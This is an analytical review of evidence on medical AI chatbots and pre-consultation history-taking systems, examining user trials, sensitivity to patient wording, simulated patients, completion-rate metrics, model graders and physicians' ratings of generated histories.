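In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, 1,298 adults in Britain took the patient's place. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* and published them in full in *Nature Medicine*. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do. There were ten scenarios, and participants chose from five courses of action that ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance (EMJ, *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*).

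The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human user, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that people using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. Neither figure was better than the control group's.

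The models alone had chosen the right action slightly more than 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The 60-point gap in identifying conditions is more striking, but the 12-point gap in choosing an action is more relevant to triage. That gap is smaller partly because the models were less accurate at choosing an action to begin with. Even when given the whole scenario, they gave the wrong advice about where to seek care more than four times in ten.

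Most of the control group used a search engine, and those participants identified the condition more than 40% of the time. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that their lead over the chatbot users was statistically meaningful.

### Where the accuracy went

The test without users scored the model's own answer, while the test with users scored the participant's final decision. In the test with users, accuracy could therefore drop when the participant described the problem and again when they interpreted the reply.

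Bean and colleagues found that participants often didn't know which details the model needed and tended to give them a few at a time. The models gave very different answers to slightly different questions and often mixed good advice with bad, which participants struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct suggestion. Ranji adds that the models sometimes focused too narrowly on a single term.

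A simulated patient can reproduce some of the problems people have in describing their symptoms, as Mansouri and colleagues' simulator does. A test like Yu and colleagues' still misses the problems people have with the model's reply, because the simulated patient never has to understand the recommendation or decide whether to follow it.

How people describe their symptoms can matter a lot. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate care. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Mahdi says nobody knows why the answers differed so much, but the first description includes a sudden onset, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The second, as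 quoted, doesn't include one, and a competent interviewer would have asked how quickly the pain came on.

One reason not to apply the Oxford gap directly to pre-consultation systems is that the Oxford participants used general chatbots and had to decide for themselves what to mention, while Yu and colleagues' system works through a list of questions and gives one recommendation. Some evidence suggests that this kind of structure helps real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a guided agent with a minimally prompted chatbot built on the same model, and found greater benefit from the guided agent in 866 conversations with 802 American adults. That agent helped people prepare for an appointment but did not triage them.

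The participants in the Oxford study weren't ill either. They had no illness to fear and could reread a doctor's description of the case, which probably made the task easier than it would be for a patient. But a person with a real headache knows what it feels like and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover.

### Have researchers repeated the test with newer models?

The three models in the Oxford trial were state of the art in late 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Most tests of newer models have left out human users. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models triaged correctly in 70.1% of answers to naturally worded messages and 63.6% in a rigid format. Researchers prepared those messages, so the result doesn't show how well the models triage when members of the public describe a problem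 in their own way.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists 6,360 participants in its registry entry. Each read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and chose one of four levels of care. They then consulted either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 physicians and to four models working alone. Because participants answered twice, the trial can measure how much each tool changes a person's decision.

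The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but excluded search engine users only if they finished in under three. The stricter limit could leave more careful participants in the DeepSeek group, which would complicate the comparison. Both DeepSeek models are also well behind current ones, so it remains unclear how much of the Oxford gap the best models of late 2026 would close.

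### The same illness in different words

A pair of headache conversations can't separate the effect of wording from chance, since a model may answer the same message differently a second time. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied wording systematically. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 1,954 cases from four collections, which included patients' Reddit posts, messages about cancer treatment and exam-style descriptions. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the tone more emotional and colloquial, which the researchers call "colorful", or more hesitant and anxious. The originals and rewrites together made 6,232 scenarios.

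Ten physicians judged 2,454 of the scenarios, and five models judged the full set. For each scenario, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether someone should see the patient in person, and whether the patient needed a test, scan or referral. The reference standard was the majority answer of three physicians who had read the original version of the scenario.

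On the original wording, GPT-4o matched the standard 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The comparison probably favours the physicians, because their votes seem to have helped set the standard. If so, 90.5% means that the three physicians split on about 28% of the questions, since each two-to-one vote counts one of them as wrong.

Colourful wording lowered accuracy by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, was the least accurate on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. A hospital that chose a model by its score on the original cases could therefore end up with one of the less stable models.

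The 10.1-point fall may overstate the effect of tone. Gourabathina and colleagues changed the tone of only the Reddit posts and cancer messages, while the original cases came from all four collections. If the baseline score covers all four, the fall partly reflects a different mix of cases. Emotional wording can also carry medical information, since a patient who calls pain unbearable may be in worse pain.

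A second analysis deals with both problems. The researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewording, and compared each with its original.

| Model | Average change over the four rewordings | Change on whether to see the patient |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 points | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 |
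| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −12.5 |

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but this is weak evidence of their consistency, because the selection had removed the cases on which their majority answer changed. The models' drops in accuracy are more informative, because the models changed their advice on cases where doctors saw no reason to.

Most of the models also recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, even when the physicians agreed that the patient didn't need it. Rewording often made this worse. In a booking system, these errors would fill appointments with people who could have stayed at home. A few models had the opposite problem in some conditions, and Qwen2.5-32B more often did harm when advising on self-care.

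All five models are now old, so the exact losses are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The test also didn't include a conversation, where a follow-up question might have cleared up a confusing message. But the method is easy to repeat, and Yu and colleagues could apply it by having their simulated patients give the same facts in several tones. Their own models are smaller than any of these five, but size alone doesn't predict how steady they would be, since the smallest model here was the steadiest.

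### People who have to follow the record

Replacing the simulated patient with a person doesn't help much if the person has to follow a script. In Thawinwisan and colleagues' study of a history-taking chatbot, six volunteers from Thailand with no medical training played the patients, typing in English. There were 66 cases, two for each of 33 common symptoms, and each volunteer played 11. They had to keep strictly to the script and answer "unknown/not specified" if it didn't cover a question. If that answer seemed implausible, they asked the researcher what to say.

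The chatbot ran on Qwen3-14B, which is about the same size as the models in Yu and colleagues' system. The researchers gave it either detailed or minimal interview instructions, and switched its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before each question, on or off. They compared these four versions with the Japanese company Ubie's commercial symptom checker, which asks multiple-choice questions. Two physicians had drawn up a checklist for each case from the facts in its description, and three physicians judged how much of it each interview had covered.

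| Version | Whole checklist | Past history | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, thinking | 72.3% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Minimal instructions, thinking | 60.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Detailed instructions, no thinking | 59.8% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| Minimal instructions, no thinking | 54.0% | 45.6% | 21.4% |
| Multiple-choice checker | 51.1% | 94.7% | 3.6% |

When run without thinking, the chatbot covered only 7.1% of the family history, although the detailed instructions told it to ask. The researchers stopped every chatbot conversation after 15 turns without warning the model, and family history came late in the prescribed order. The chatbot may have run out of turns while still asking about the present illness.

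Even with patients who never forgot anything or changed the subject, the best version missed more than a quarter of the checklist. Averaged over all versions, checklist coverage was 77.6% for palpitations but below 48% for fever and for nausea and vomiting, which can have causes in many parts of the body. These differences are uncertain because there were only two cases per symptom.

Because the simulated patients followed scripts, a useful question earned no credit if the case description didn't contain the answer, and no patient gave a muddled account. The results are good evidence of how instructions and reasoning affect the questions a chatbot asks, but little evidence of what it would learn from a worried person with a fever.

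### Do simulated patients talk like people?

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models with human actors playing patients. The actors had been recorded in 21 interviews about respiratory illness, with 1,095 exchanges in total. The researchers wrote up each patient's details and had the models answer the clinician's questions from the recordings in their original order.

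Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors in what they said. The models' way of speaking was less similar. The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close to that, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 and Mixtral 89.7. All ten models used a more varied vocabulary and fewer interjections, such as "um" and "well", than the actors.

The models' answers also stayed closer to the question. On one measure of similarity in meaning between question and answer, the models scored between 0.665 and 0.730 and the actors 0.597. A patient who always answers the question, at three times the usual length, is probably easier to interview than a real one, since a long answer may include facts that nobody has asked for yet.

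The study couldn't measure that advantage because the clinician's questions were fixed in advance and didn't respond to the models' answers. Actors are also an imperfect standard, since they have learned a case too. The ten models included none from Yu and colleagues' system, so the way that system's simulated patients talk has not been measured.

High ratings for realism are a weaker check, because a rater who reads one transcript at a time can't judge whether the patients as a group resemble those of a real clinic. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) had four models write 40 consultations about plastic surgery. Three clinically trained raters gave them average scores above 4.5 out of 5 on most criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got a perfect 5 for realism. Yet all 40 patients were women, none was over 65, and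 ten were called Maria. Record-based simulators are less likely to produce such an unrepresentative group because the records supply the patients' age and sex, though the patients may still all sound alike.

### What would justify relying on simulated patients?

Simulated patients make it practical to run many tests. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts*, a 2025 paper, tested a system that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The system took the correct path in 99.1% of 37,200 simulated tests. At five minutes each, that many conversations with people would take 3,100 hours. Like old records, simulated patients are safe to test on, and developers can reuse them after every change to a system.

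Improvements made in simulation can carry over to people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an interviewing agent trained on simulated consultations. When psychiatrists played the patients, independent psychiatrists rated the agent's diagnostic reasoning above that of the original model. The agent invented clinical details in 1 of 60 consultations, compared with 5 of 60 for the original model, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Because psychiatrists know what a good history contains, they may also have given more helpful answers than real patients would.

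Failures in simulation are also informative, since a system that misses important facts with a cooperative simulated patient will probably miss them with a real one. Success is harder to interpret, and a developer who wants to rely on it needs to compare it directly with results from people. *PSI-Bench* (2026) makes a partial comparison by scoring simulated patients with depression against human conversations, and its scores agree strongly with the judgement of mental health professionals. But even a simulator that resembles people can give a wrong estimate of how accurate the system interviewing it would be with real patients.

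A hospital could test this with its own patients. Each patient would answer the system's questions before the visit, and a doctor who hadn't seen the system's notes would then take a history as usual. The researchers would build a simulated patient from the doctor's record and run the system again on that simulation. Clinicians would independently choose the correct department, and their choice would be the reference standard for both runs.

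In an invented example with 400 patients, the system chooses correctly for 348 of the simulated patients (87%) and 316 of the real ones (79%). It is right in both runs for 300 people, only with the simulated patient for 48, and only with the real one for 16. The simulation therefore overstates accuracy by 8 percentage points. Because the same people appear in both runs, the margin of error depends mainly on the 64 cases where the results differ:

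1.96 × √( 48 + 16 − (48 − 16)² / 400 ) / 400 = 3.8 percentage points

The true overstatement is then probably between 4 and 12 points, and the hospital could allow for it when reading later simulated results. The hospital would also want separate figures for older patients and for patients who struggle to describe their symptoms, since the gap may be much wider for them.

A developer who only wants to choose between two versions of a system can use simulated scores that are too high, as long as the version that does better with simulated patients also does better with people. To check this, the developer would include both versions in the comparison and randomly assign patients to one or the other. The developer would need to repeat the check whenever they replaced the model that plays the patient, because scores in Liu and colleagues' referral benchmark shifted when that model was changed.

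## What do task-completion rates and automatic quality scores count?

Department accuracy is compared with a label from outside the system, but the 98.2% completion rate that Yu and colleagues report depends on the judgement of a language model inside the system. Their automatic quality scores depend on the judgement of a different language model.

### How the system closes a subtask

After each answer, the Monitor closes any subtask whose score passes 0.85. The score reflects whether the content makes clinical sense and is complete. A consultation counts as a failure if the department, present illness or past history is still unfinished after 30 rounds.

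The Monitor evaluates only the draft, so it cannot check whether an answer is true. If the simulated patient denied an allergy that was in the record, the allergy subtask could still close. A subtask may also close before the system has asked the most important question. In the neck-pain example, the system asked about numbness, dizziness and vision. If the Monitor accepted that as a complete account of accompanying symptoms, the subtask would close without a question about fever, which can be a sign of meningitis in someone with a stiff neck.

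Under the published rule, a closed subtask never reopens, so the Monitor's errors don't cancel out. Scoring a finished subtask too low leads to one more question, but scoring an unfinished one too high permanently ends questioning on that topic. Suppose the Monitor has a 2% chance of wrongly passing an unfinished subtask at each check. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong closure over ten rounds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A model that receives almost the same draft each time will probably repeat its earlier score, so the true figure would be lower, but the errors would still bias completion rates upwards.

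Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically optimise the 0.85 threshold. They point out that a higher threshold would cause redundant questions and a lower one would risk missing details. A developer could also report a higher completion rate by lowering the threshold to 0.70, even though the interviews were no better.

Other researchers have tied coverage to something outside the interviewer. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, divides each patient's record into checkpoints and counts the share that the interview brings out:

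coverage = checkpoints elicited / checkpoints in the record

*SparkMe* (2026), a paper on research interviews, uses a language model to score coverage much as the Monitor does, but three people also scored the same 100 sets of interview notes. Their scores were all within one point of each other on a five-point scale for 82% of the notes, and the model's agreement with them was moderate to high. Yu and colleagues report no such check on the Monitor.

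### What is 98.2% a percentage of?

Yu and colleagues don't say outright what the 98.2% completion rate is a percentage of. They describe it as task completion "across the 13 subtasks", which suggests the share of subtasks completed. But they also classify whole consultations as finished or failed, so it could be the share of consultations that finished.

If the completion rate is the share of subtasks completed, the average consultation leaves 13 × 0.018 = 0.23 subtasks incomplete, or about 321 across 1,372 consultations. The number of patients affected depends on how these subtasks are spread across consultations.

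| | Controller chooses the order (98.2%) | Fixed order (93.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open subtasks per consultation | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Consultations with a gap, if each of them leaves all 13 open | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Consultations with a gap, if subtasks stay open independently | 21% | 61% |
| Consultations with a gap, if none leaves more than one open | 23% | 90% |

The true figure is probably somewhere between the extremes, because a consultation that runs out of rounds is likely to leave several subtasks unfinished. A hospital that took 98.2% to mean that fewer than 2 patients in 100 have an incomplete history could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

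Another published result provides some evidence about the denominator. Across the two history groups combined, GPT-OSS 20B left 55.43% as many cases unfinished as Qwen3-8B and 8.08% as many as Phi4-14B. The smallest whole numbers that fit both percentages are 51, 92 and 631. Each consultation can be counted at most twice, so 51 unfinished cases must come from at least 26 consultations. If 98.2% were the share of consultations finished, there would be only 25 failures. The subtask reading therefore fits slightly better, if both results come from the same run.

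In the same results, the completion rate depends considerably on the model. Phi4-14B left 631 cases unfinished, so at least 316 consultations, or 23%, ended with part of the history missing. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the framework as showing "strong robustness" with this model.

None of these rates can be compared with the 87.7% completion rate from a study of Google's AMIE system, because that study involved real patients, who can stop answering.

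### Did the Controller conduct better interviews?

Letting the Controller choose the next subtask, instead of following a fixed order, cut the number of open subtasks by about three quarters. The improvement may be real, because a fixed sequence can waste rounds on a question the patient can't answer, while the Controller can move on and come back to it later.

The Controller chooses from the list that the Monitor keeps, and the Monitor's scores determine the completion rate. Some of the gain could therefore come from raising those scores more efficiently, without learning more about the patient. The automatic evaluator provides a partial check, because it compares the finished history with the original record. It also favoured the Controller on most aspects, including the present illness and past history. The fixed order remained competitive on clinical inquiry, the aspect that most closely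 reflects the quality of the questions. In a stronger test, clinicians would read pairs of interviews with the same patient without knowing which method produced each one.

### Covering a topic without following it up

An interviewer can cover more topics than a clinician and still miss important information. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and GPT-4o interviewed the same two simulated psychiatric patients. Each clinician did one interview of about 20 minutes. GPT-4o did ten interviews, sending about as many messages as the clinicians had.

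| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Facts present in the case and brought out | 7 of 18 | 22 of 25 |
| Interviews that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Identified concerns explored in useful detail | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

In six of its ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging a safety concern the patient had disclosed. One patient said they sometimes got tired of everything but denied any plan to act on it, and GPT-4o next asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer from the same patient spent six consecutive turns on it, asking about hopelessness, passive thoughts of death and access to means. A rule like the Monitor's might have closed the topic after GPT-4o's single question.

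The counts of 2 of 3 and 3 of 9 are far too small to estimate a rate, but the transcripts clearly show the failure. The list of facts also put the clinicians at a disadvantage. It included topics such as employment, living situation, children and tobacco, so a clinician who spent longer on the patient's suicidal thoughts had less time to collect points.

Shi and colleagues also looked for definite answers on topics that the interview had never raised. These made up 21 of 37 cases for GPT-4o and 5 of 18 for the clinicians. All were "no", and nearly all were correct, because "no" is the usual answer to these questions. An accuracy check would therefore catch few of these answers, but answering "no" would harm the rare patient for whom the answer is yes, such as one with a drug allergy that nobody asked about.

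### Scoring the history against diagnostic guidelines

A better completion measure might give more credit for the facts that matter most to the diagnosis. EPAG, a benchmark from the Korean company AITRICS and its academic partners, takes this approach. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) created 520 synthetic patients, covering 26 diseases that a doctor could reasonably identify from conversation alone. Clinicians compiled a guideline for each disease and rated the importance of each feature as high or medium. For breast cancer, they rated a lump that can be felt as high and a new difference in breast size as medium.

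The scoring works as follows.

1. The model under test receives the patient's chief complaint, age, sex, height and weight, and asks five multiple-choice questions.
2. A simulated patient chooses an answer to each.
3. Another model splits the dialogue into single facts, including symptoms the patient doesn't have, and removes duplicates.
4. A further model matches each fact to the guideline for the patient's disease. A match earns 2 points for a feature of high importance and 1 point for one of medium importance.
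5. Separately, a model reads the dialogue and names the likely diseases.

Clinicians also conducted interviews, which went through the same scoring. The table shows some of the results.

| Interviewer | Weighted guideline score | Correct disease named first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.12 | 74.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.12 | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.75 | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.59 | 69.2% |
| Clinicians | 7.29 | 68.2% |
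| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.80 | 58.1% |

These models are old, but the two columns are still worth comparing. The best interviewer did well on both measures and the weakest did badly on both. Between them, GPT-4o-mini collected more guideline points than GPT-4o or the clinicians, but its histories led to fewer correct diagnoses.

Seo and colleagues then extended the interviews from five questions to as many as nine. The guideline scores rose, but diagnostic accuracy did not. In one example, five questions to a patient with reduced urine and flank pain led to the correct diagnosis of acute kidney injury. After a sixth question added that the pain was 7 out of 10, the diagnosis changed to a urinary stone, although the history already included no previous stones.

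The language of the interview had a similar effect. Qwen2.5 models earned higher guideline scores in Korean, where they asked about a wider range of symptoms, but diagnosed more accurately in English, where they pursued a single symptom in more depth.

The experiments show that a count of relevant facts can rise while the result those facts are supposed to improve stays the same. Longer histories may still help doctors. GPT-4o-mini made every diagnosis in these tests, and a small model may be easily distracted by an extra detail. Seo and colleagues accept that a physician could find the severity of the pain useful.

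The guideline score is also limited because it gives credit only for features of the disease the patient actually has. A careful doctor would also ask questions to rule out more dangerous illnesses, but these get no credit unless they match one of those features. GPT-4o-mini also did the splitting and matching. To check this, a clinician scored one dialogue for each disease, and the clinician's average scores did not differ significantly from the automatic ones. But with only 26 dialogues, this check could easily have missed a moderate difference, and similar averages don't show that the clinician and the model agreed about individual dialogues.

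### The automatic evaluator

The Evaluator scores the interview on clinical inquiry, communication quality, information completeness and overall professionalism. It gives three more scores by comparing the written history with the original record. GPT-OSS 20B did all the grading, including for consultations it had conducted itself.

| Part of the history | Similarity to the record (Evaluator, 0 to 5) | Physicians' rating (1 to 5) |
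|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 4.25 | 4.56 |
| Present illness | 3.71 | 4.48 |
| Past history | 3.99 | 4.69 |

The gap for the present illness is 0.77 points, partly because one scale runs from 0 to 5 and the other from 1 to 5. A score of 3.71 is 74% of the way from 0 to 5, which corresponds to 3.97 on the 1-to-5 scale and reduces the gap by about a third.

The rest isn't necessarily an error by the Evaluator or the physicians. If the record mentions an X-ray that the system never asked about, the Evaluator can detect the omission. The physicians read the new history with only a few turns of dialogue, so they could easily take it for complete. The Evaluator may also mark down a history for omitting a detail that no doctor would want included.

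Yu and colleagues recognise that the two kinds of score assess different things, but they also write that the "general alignment" between them provides complementary validation. Two high averages are weak evidence of alignment, because the Evaluator and the physicians could both average above 3.7 while disagreeing about which histories were good. To test for alignment, the researchers would need to compare the two sets of scores for each of the 40 consultations that both had graded.

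The automatic scores also fit poorly with the completion rates. Phi4-14B left about 12 times as many cases unfinished as GPT-OSS 20B, yet both averaged 3.99 for similarity to the record, and Phi4-14B scored slightly higher for the interview. The Evaluator may have graded only finished consultations, but if it didn't, at least one of the two measures is missing something important.

### How well do model graders agree with clinicians?

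Models agree with physicians most closely when they only have to check whether something is present. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician grade 12 medical students' interviews with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Both models agreed almost perfectly with the physician on whether the student had elicited each of 55 items of history, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement was lower on 19 items about the student's reasoning, plan and counselling, with a kappa of 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini.

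A larger study from Peking Union Medical College Hospital found weaker agreement on overall scores. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3's scores with those of teachers who had watched 92 students take a history. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the students, was 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. Compared with the teachers' scores, DeepSeek-V3's were relatively high for the weaker students. Most students scored above 90 out of 100, which lowers the correlation, and the teachers differed in how strictly they marked.

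Human disagreement limits how well any grader can do. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automatic grader applied explicit criteria to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers and agreed with the majority of three physicians at a kappa of 0.86. Individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues' judgments. The physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, and the researchers warn against treating the grader's higher values there as an advantage.

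Judging whether something important is missing seems to be much harder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as graders of chatbots' answers to patients. The chance that a grader would score a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guesswork. When a model and a clinician both considered an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that might fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model cited missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The graders included older models, and newer ones may do better.

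Model graders can also be too lenient about missing information. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of patients' last messages and tested whether chatbots responded with suitable caution. Four recent models graded a sample of 50 responses and approved between 66% and 84% of them. One independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. Some questions were still answerable after the deletion, but the gap between models and clinicians was wider in cases where important clinical information was missing. This leniency could make the "information completeness" score less reliable, because an incomplete history also lacks information.

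The choice of grader can change the results too. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models as graders, giving them the same instructions for scoring answers to diagnostic cases. In one set of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians matched one another. GPT-5 matched them 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 28%. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 46% to 61% after training that included 93 physician-scored responses to two of these cases. A hospital could therefore adapt a grader to its own doctors' standards with fairly little scoring from them, though the grader would also learn any leniency in those standards.

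Evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference. Afrasyab found that graders tended to favour models from their own company, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) also reports strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, whose rankings of the systems correlated negatively with the specialists'. In Yu and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS 20B shows no obvious self-preference, since it rated Phi4-14B's consultations at least as highly as its own, but settling the question would require a different grader.

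Given findings like these, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately for each criterion. The Evaluator would need seven checks, because its scores for clinical inquiry could be unreliable even if it agreed well with physicians on past history.

### Finding stalled interviews and comparing versions

A completion rate helps developers see which consultations got stuck and which subtasks remained open, so they can read those dialogues first. Yu and colleagues' rate levelled off around round 25, which suggests that allowing more than 30 rounds would achieve little. Phi4-14B's unfinished cases are a good reason not to choose that model, whatever its quality scores.

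Both kinds of automatic score can also help compare versions of a system, as long as the grader, threshold and simulated patients stay the same. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored seven versions of a note-writing system from Canvas Medical, where some of the researchers work. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and a language model applied them to every version. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% for four versions, then rose to about 95% when the company updated the underlying models. Repeated scoring of the same note usually gave the same result, so grading noise is unlikely to explain the jump.

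The evidence that these criteria capture clinical quality is weaker than the score gap suggests. Shah and colleagues report that the notes clinicians preferred typically scored far above the ones they liked least. But the researchers accepted a set of criteria only if it scored the preferred note above the least-liked one in three separate runs, and just over half of the sets passed. This rule guaranteed that the preferred note would score higher, but it didn't determine the size of the gap.

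Yu and colleagues could make their completion rate much more informative by having clinicians check a random sample of the subtasks counted as complete against the dialogue. If the clinicians reviewed 300 and found that 30 were not adequately covered, the corrected rate would be 0.982 × 0.90, or 88.4%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The clinicians could also note any important questions that the interview never asked, since these omissions cannot be detected from any score based on the 13 subtasks.

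## What are physicians judging when they give a history four or five out of five?

Eighteen licensed physicians rated the histories that Yu and colleagues' system wrote, but they saw only 5 of the 20 turns in each dialogue. The researchers drew 40 of the 1,372 cases at random, chose the turns at random too, and presented them with the finished chief complaint, present illness and past history. Nine physicians rated each case, giving each part of the history a whole number from 1 to 5. Using extracts was reasonable because it kept the reading load manageable. Yu and colleagues don't report showing the physicians the medical record behind each case.

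A doctor can tell from this material whether a history is clear, well ordered and medically plausible. Omissions are much harder to see, because a symptom the system never asked about appears in neither the dialogue nor the history. If the patient mentioned a fever but the system left it out of the history, there is a 25% chance that the five turns include the one where the patient mentioned it. If the rater needs to see two particular turns, for instance because the patient gave contradictory answers, the chance that both are included is about 5%.

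An invented denial is even harder to detect. If the history includes "no known allergies", a sceptical rater would have to read all 20 turns to confirm that nobody had asked about allergies. Extra raters wouldn't help, since all nine seem to have received the same five turns.

AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up, make both kinds of error. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that symptoms patients mentioned were among the items most often left out, even from otherwise detailed summaries. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff reported invented content, including drug allergies. These staff were trying the tool in their own clinics, so they could compare the notes with their memory of the consultation. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher quoted in The Hospitalist, warns that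 AI tends to fill gaps with plausible wording, which can hide an omission.

### A perfect score for the neck-pain case

A rater may have to accept parts of a history without being able to check them, as in the neck-pain consultation. All nine physicians gave its written past history 5 out of 5. That history reports no operations and no drug or food allergies, but the dialogue excerpt in the March 2026 revision covers neither subject. Those answers may be in the turns left out of the excerpt.

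The past history also has obvious gaps. It doesn't mention vaccinations or blood transfusions, although each is one of the system's five past-history subtasks. The present illness section omits earlier tests and treatment, and sleep and appetite, although these belong to two of the system's six present-illness subtasks. Six physicians gave the history a 5 and three gave it a 4. Yu and colleagues take these scores as evidence of "clinically accurate and comprehensive documentation".

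The physicians may have been right not to care about transfusions in someone with a stiff neck. If so, a 5 means that the history is good enough for this complaint. That is useful to know, but it doesn't confirm that the system collected everything on its list.

The date of the cramp matters more. The patient described it when asked how the pain started, but the written history dates it to one day ago. Two weeks of pain that began with a cramp is clinically different from two weeks of pain with a sudden cramp yesterday. Unless another turn settled the date, the physicians either missed the discrepancy, thought it minor or didn't see the relevant exchange.

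Yu and colleagues suggest in their limitations that the high scores mean clinically significant errors were rare. That is reasonable for errors a doctor could spot in the finished text, such as an impossible combination of symptoms, but the ratings provide very little evidence about missing symptoms or false denials. The researchers kept the physicians anonymous and couldn't analyse their views on safety by specialty, although they note that doctors in high-acuity specialties may be stricter.

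### What does 4.5 mean?

Yu and colleagues describe what several of the automatic evaluator's scores mean. A past history earns a 5 if it closely matches the true one and a 3 if it covers most key elements with minor deviations. They mention "standardized criteria" for the physicians but don't describe what the physicians' scores mean. One doctor might give a 5 to any history they could work from, while another might give it only to a history they couldn't improve.

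Training can reduce this ambiguity. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, seven general practice doctors attended two 90-minute workshops, where they practised on trial records and agreed on how to create and rate the summaries.

Even with clear definitions, an average near the top of a five-point scale is insensitive to rare, serious errors. Suppose 4 of the 40 past histories wrongly deny an allergy. A third of the raters notice, and each takes off two points. The average falls by

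0.10 × 1/3 × 2 = 0.07 points

so a set of histories that would have averaged 4.76 without the errors averages 4.69 with them. Readers would hardly notice the difference, but four patients in 40 would have a dangerous mistake in their notes. The ceiling also hides improvement, because a far better system could gain at most 0.31 points on an average of 4.69.

Medical students' notes also often get high scores. *Medical Student Note Quality on a Pediatrics Core Clerkship Differs by Service* reports scores out of 5 for nine qualities of students' notes. The median was 4 for most qualities, and the median totals for four groups of notes ranged from 34 to 39 out of 45, or about 3.8 to 4.3 per quality. These scores show that work can get a 4 without being expert, though they aren't comparable with Yu and colleagues' averages because the raters, questions and notes all differ.

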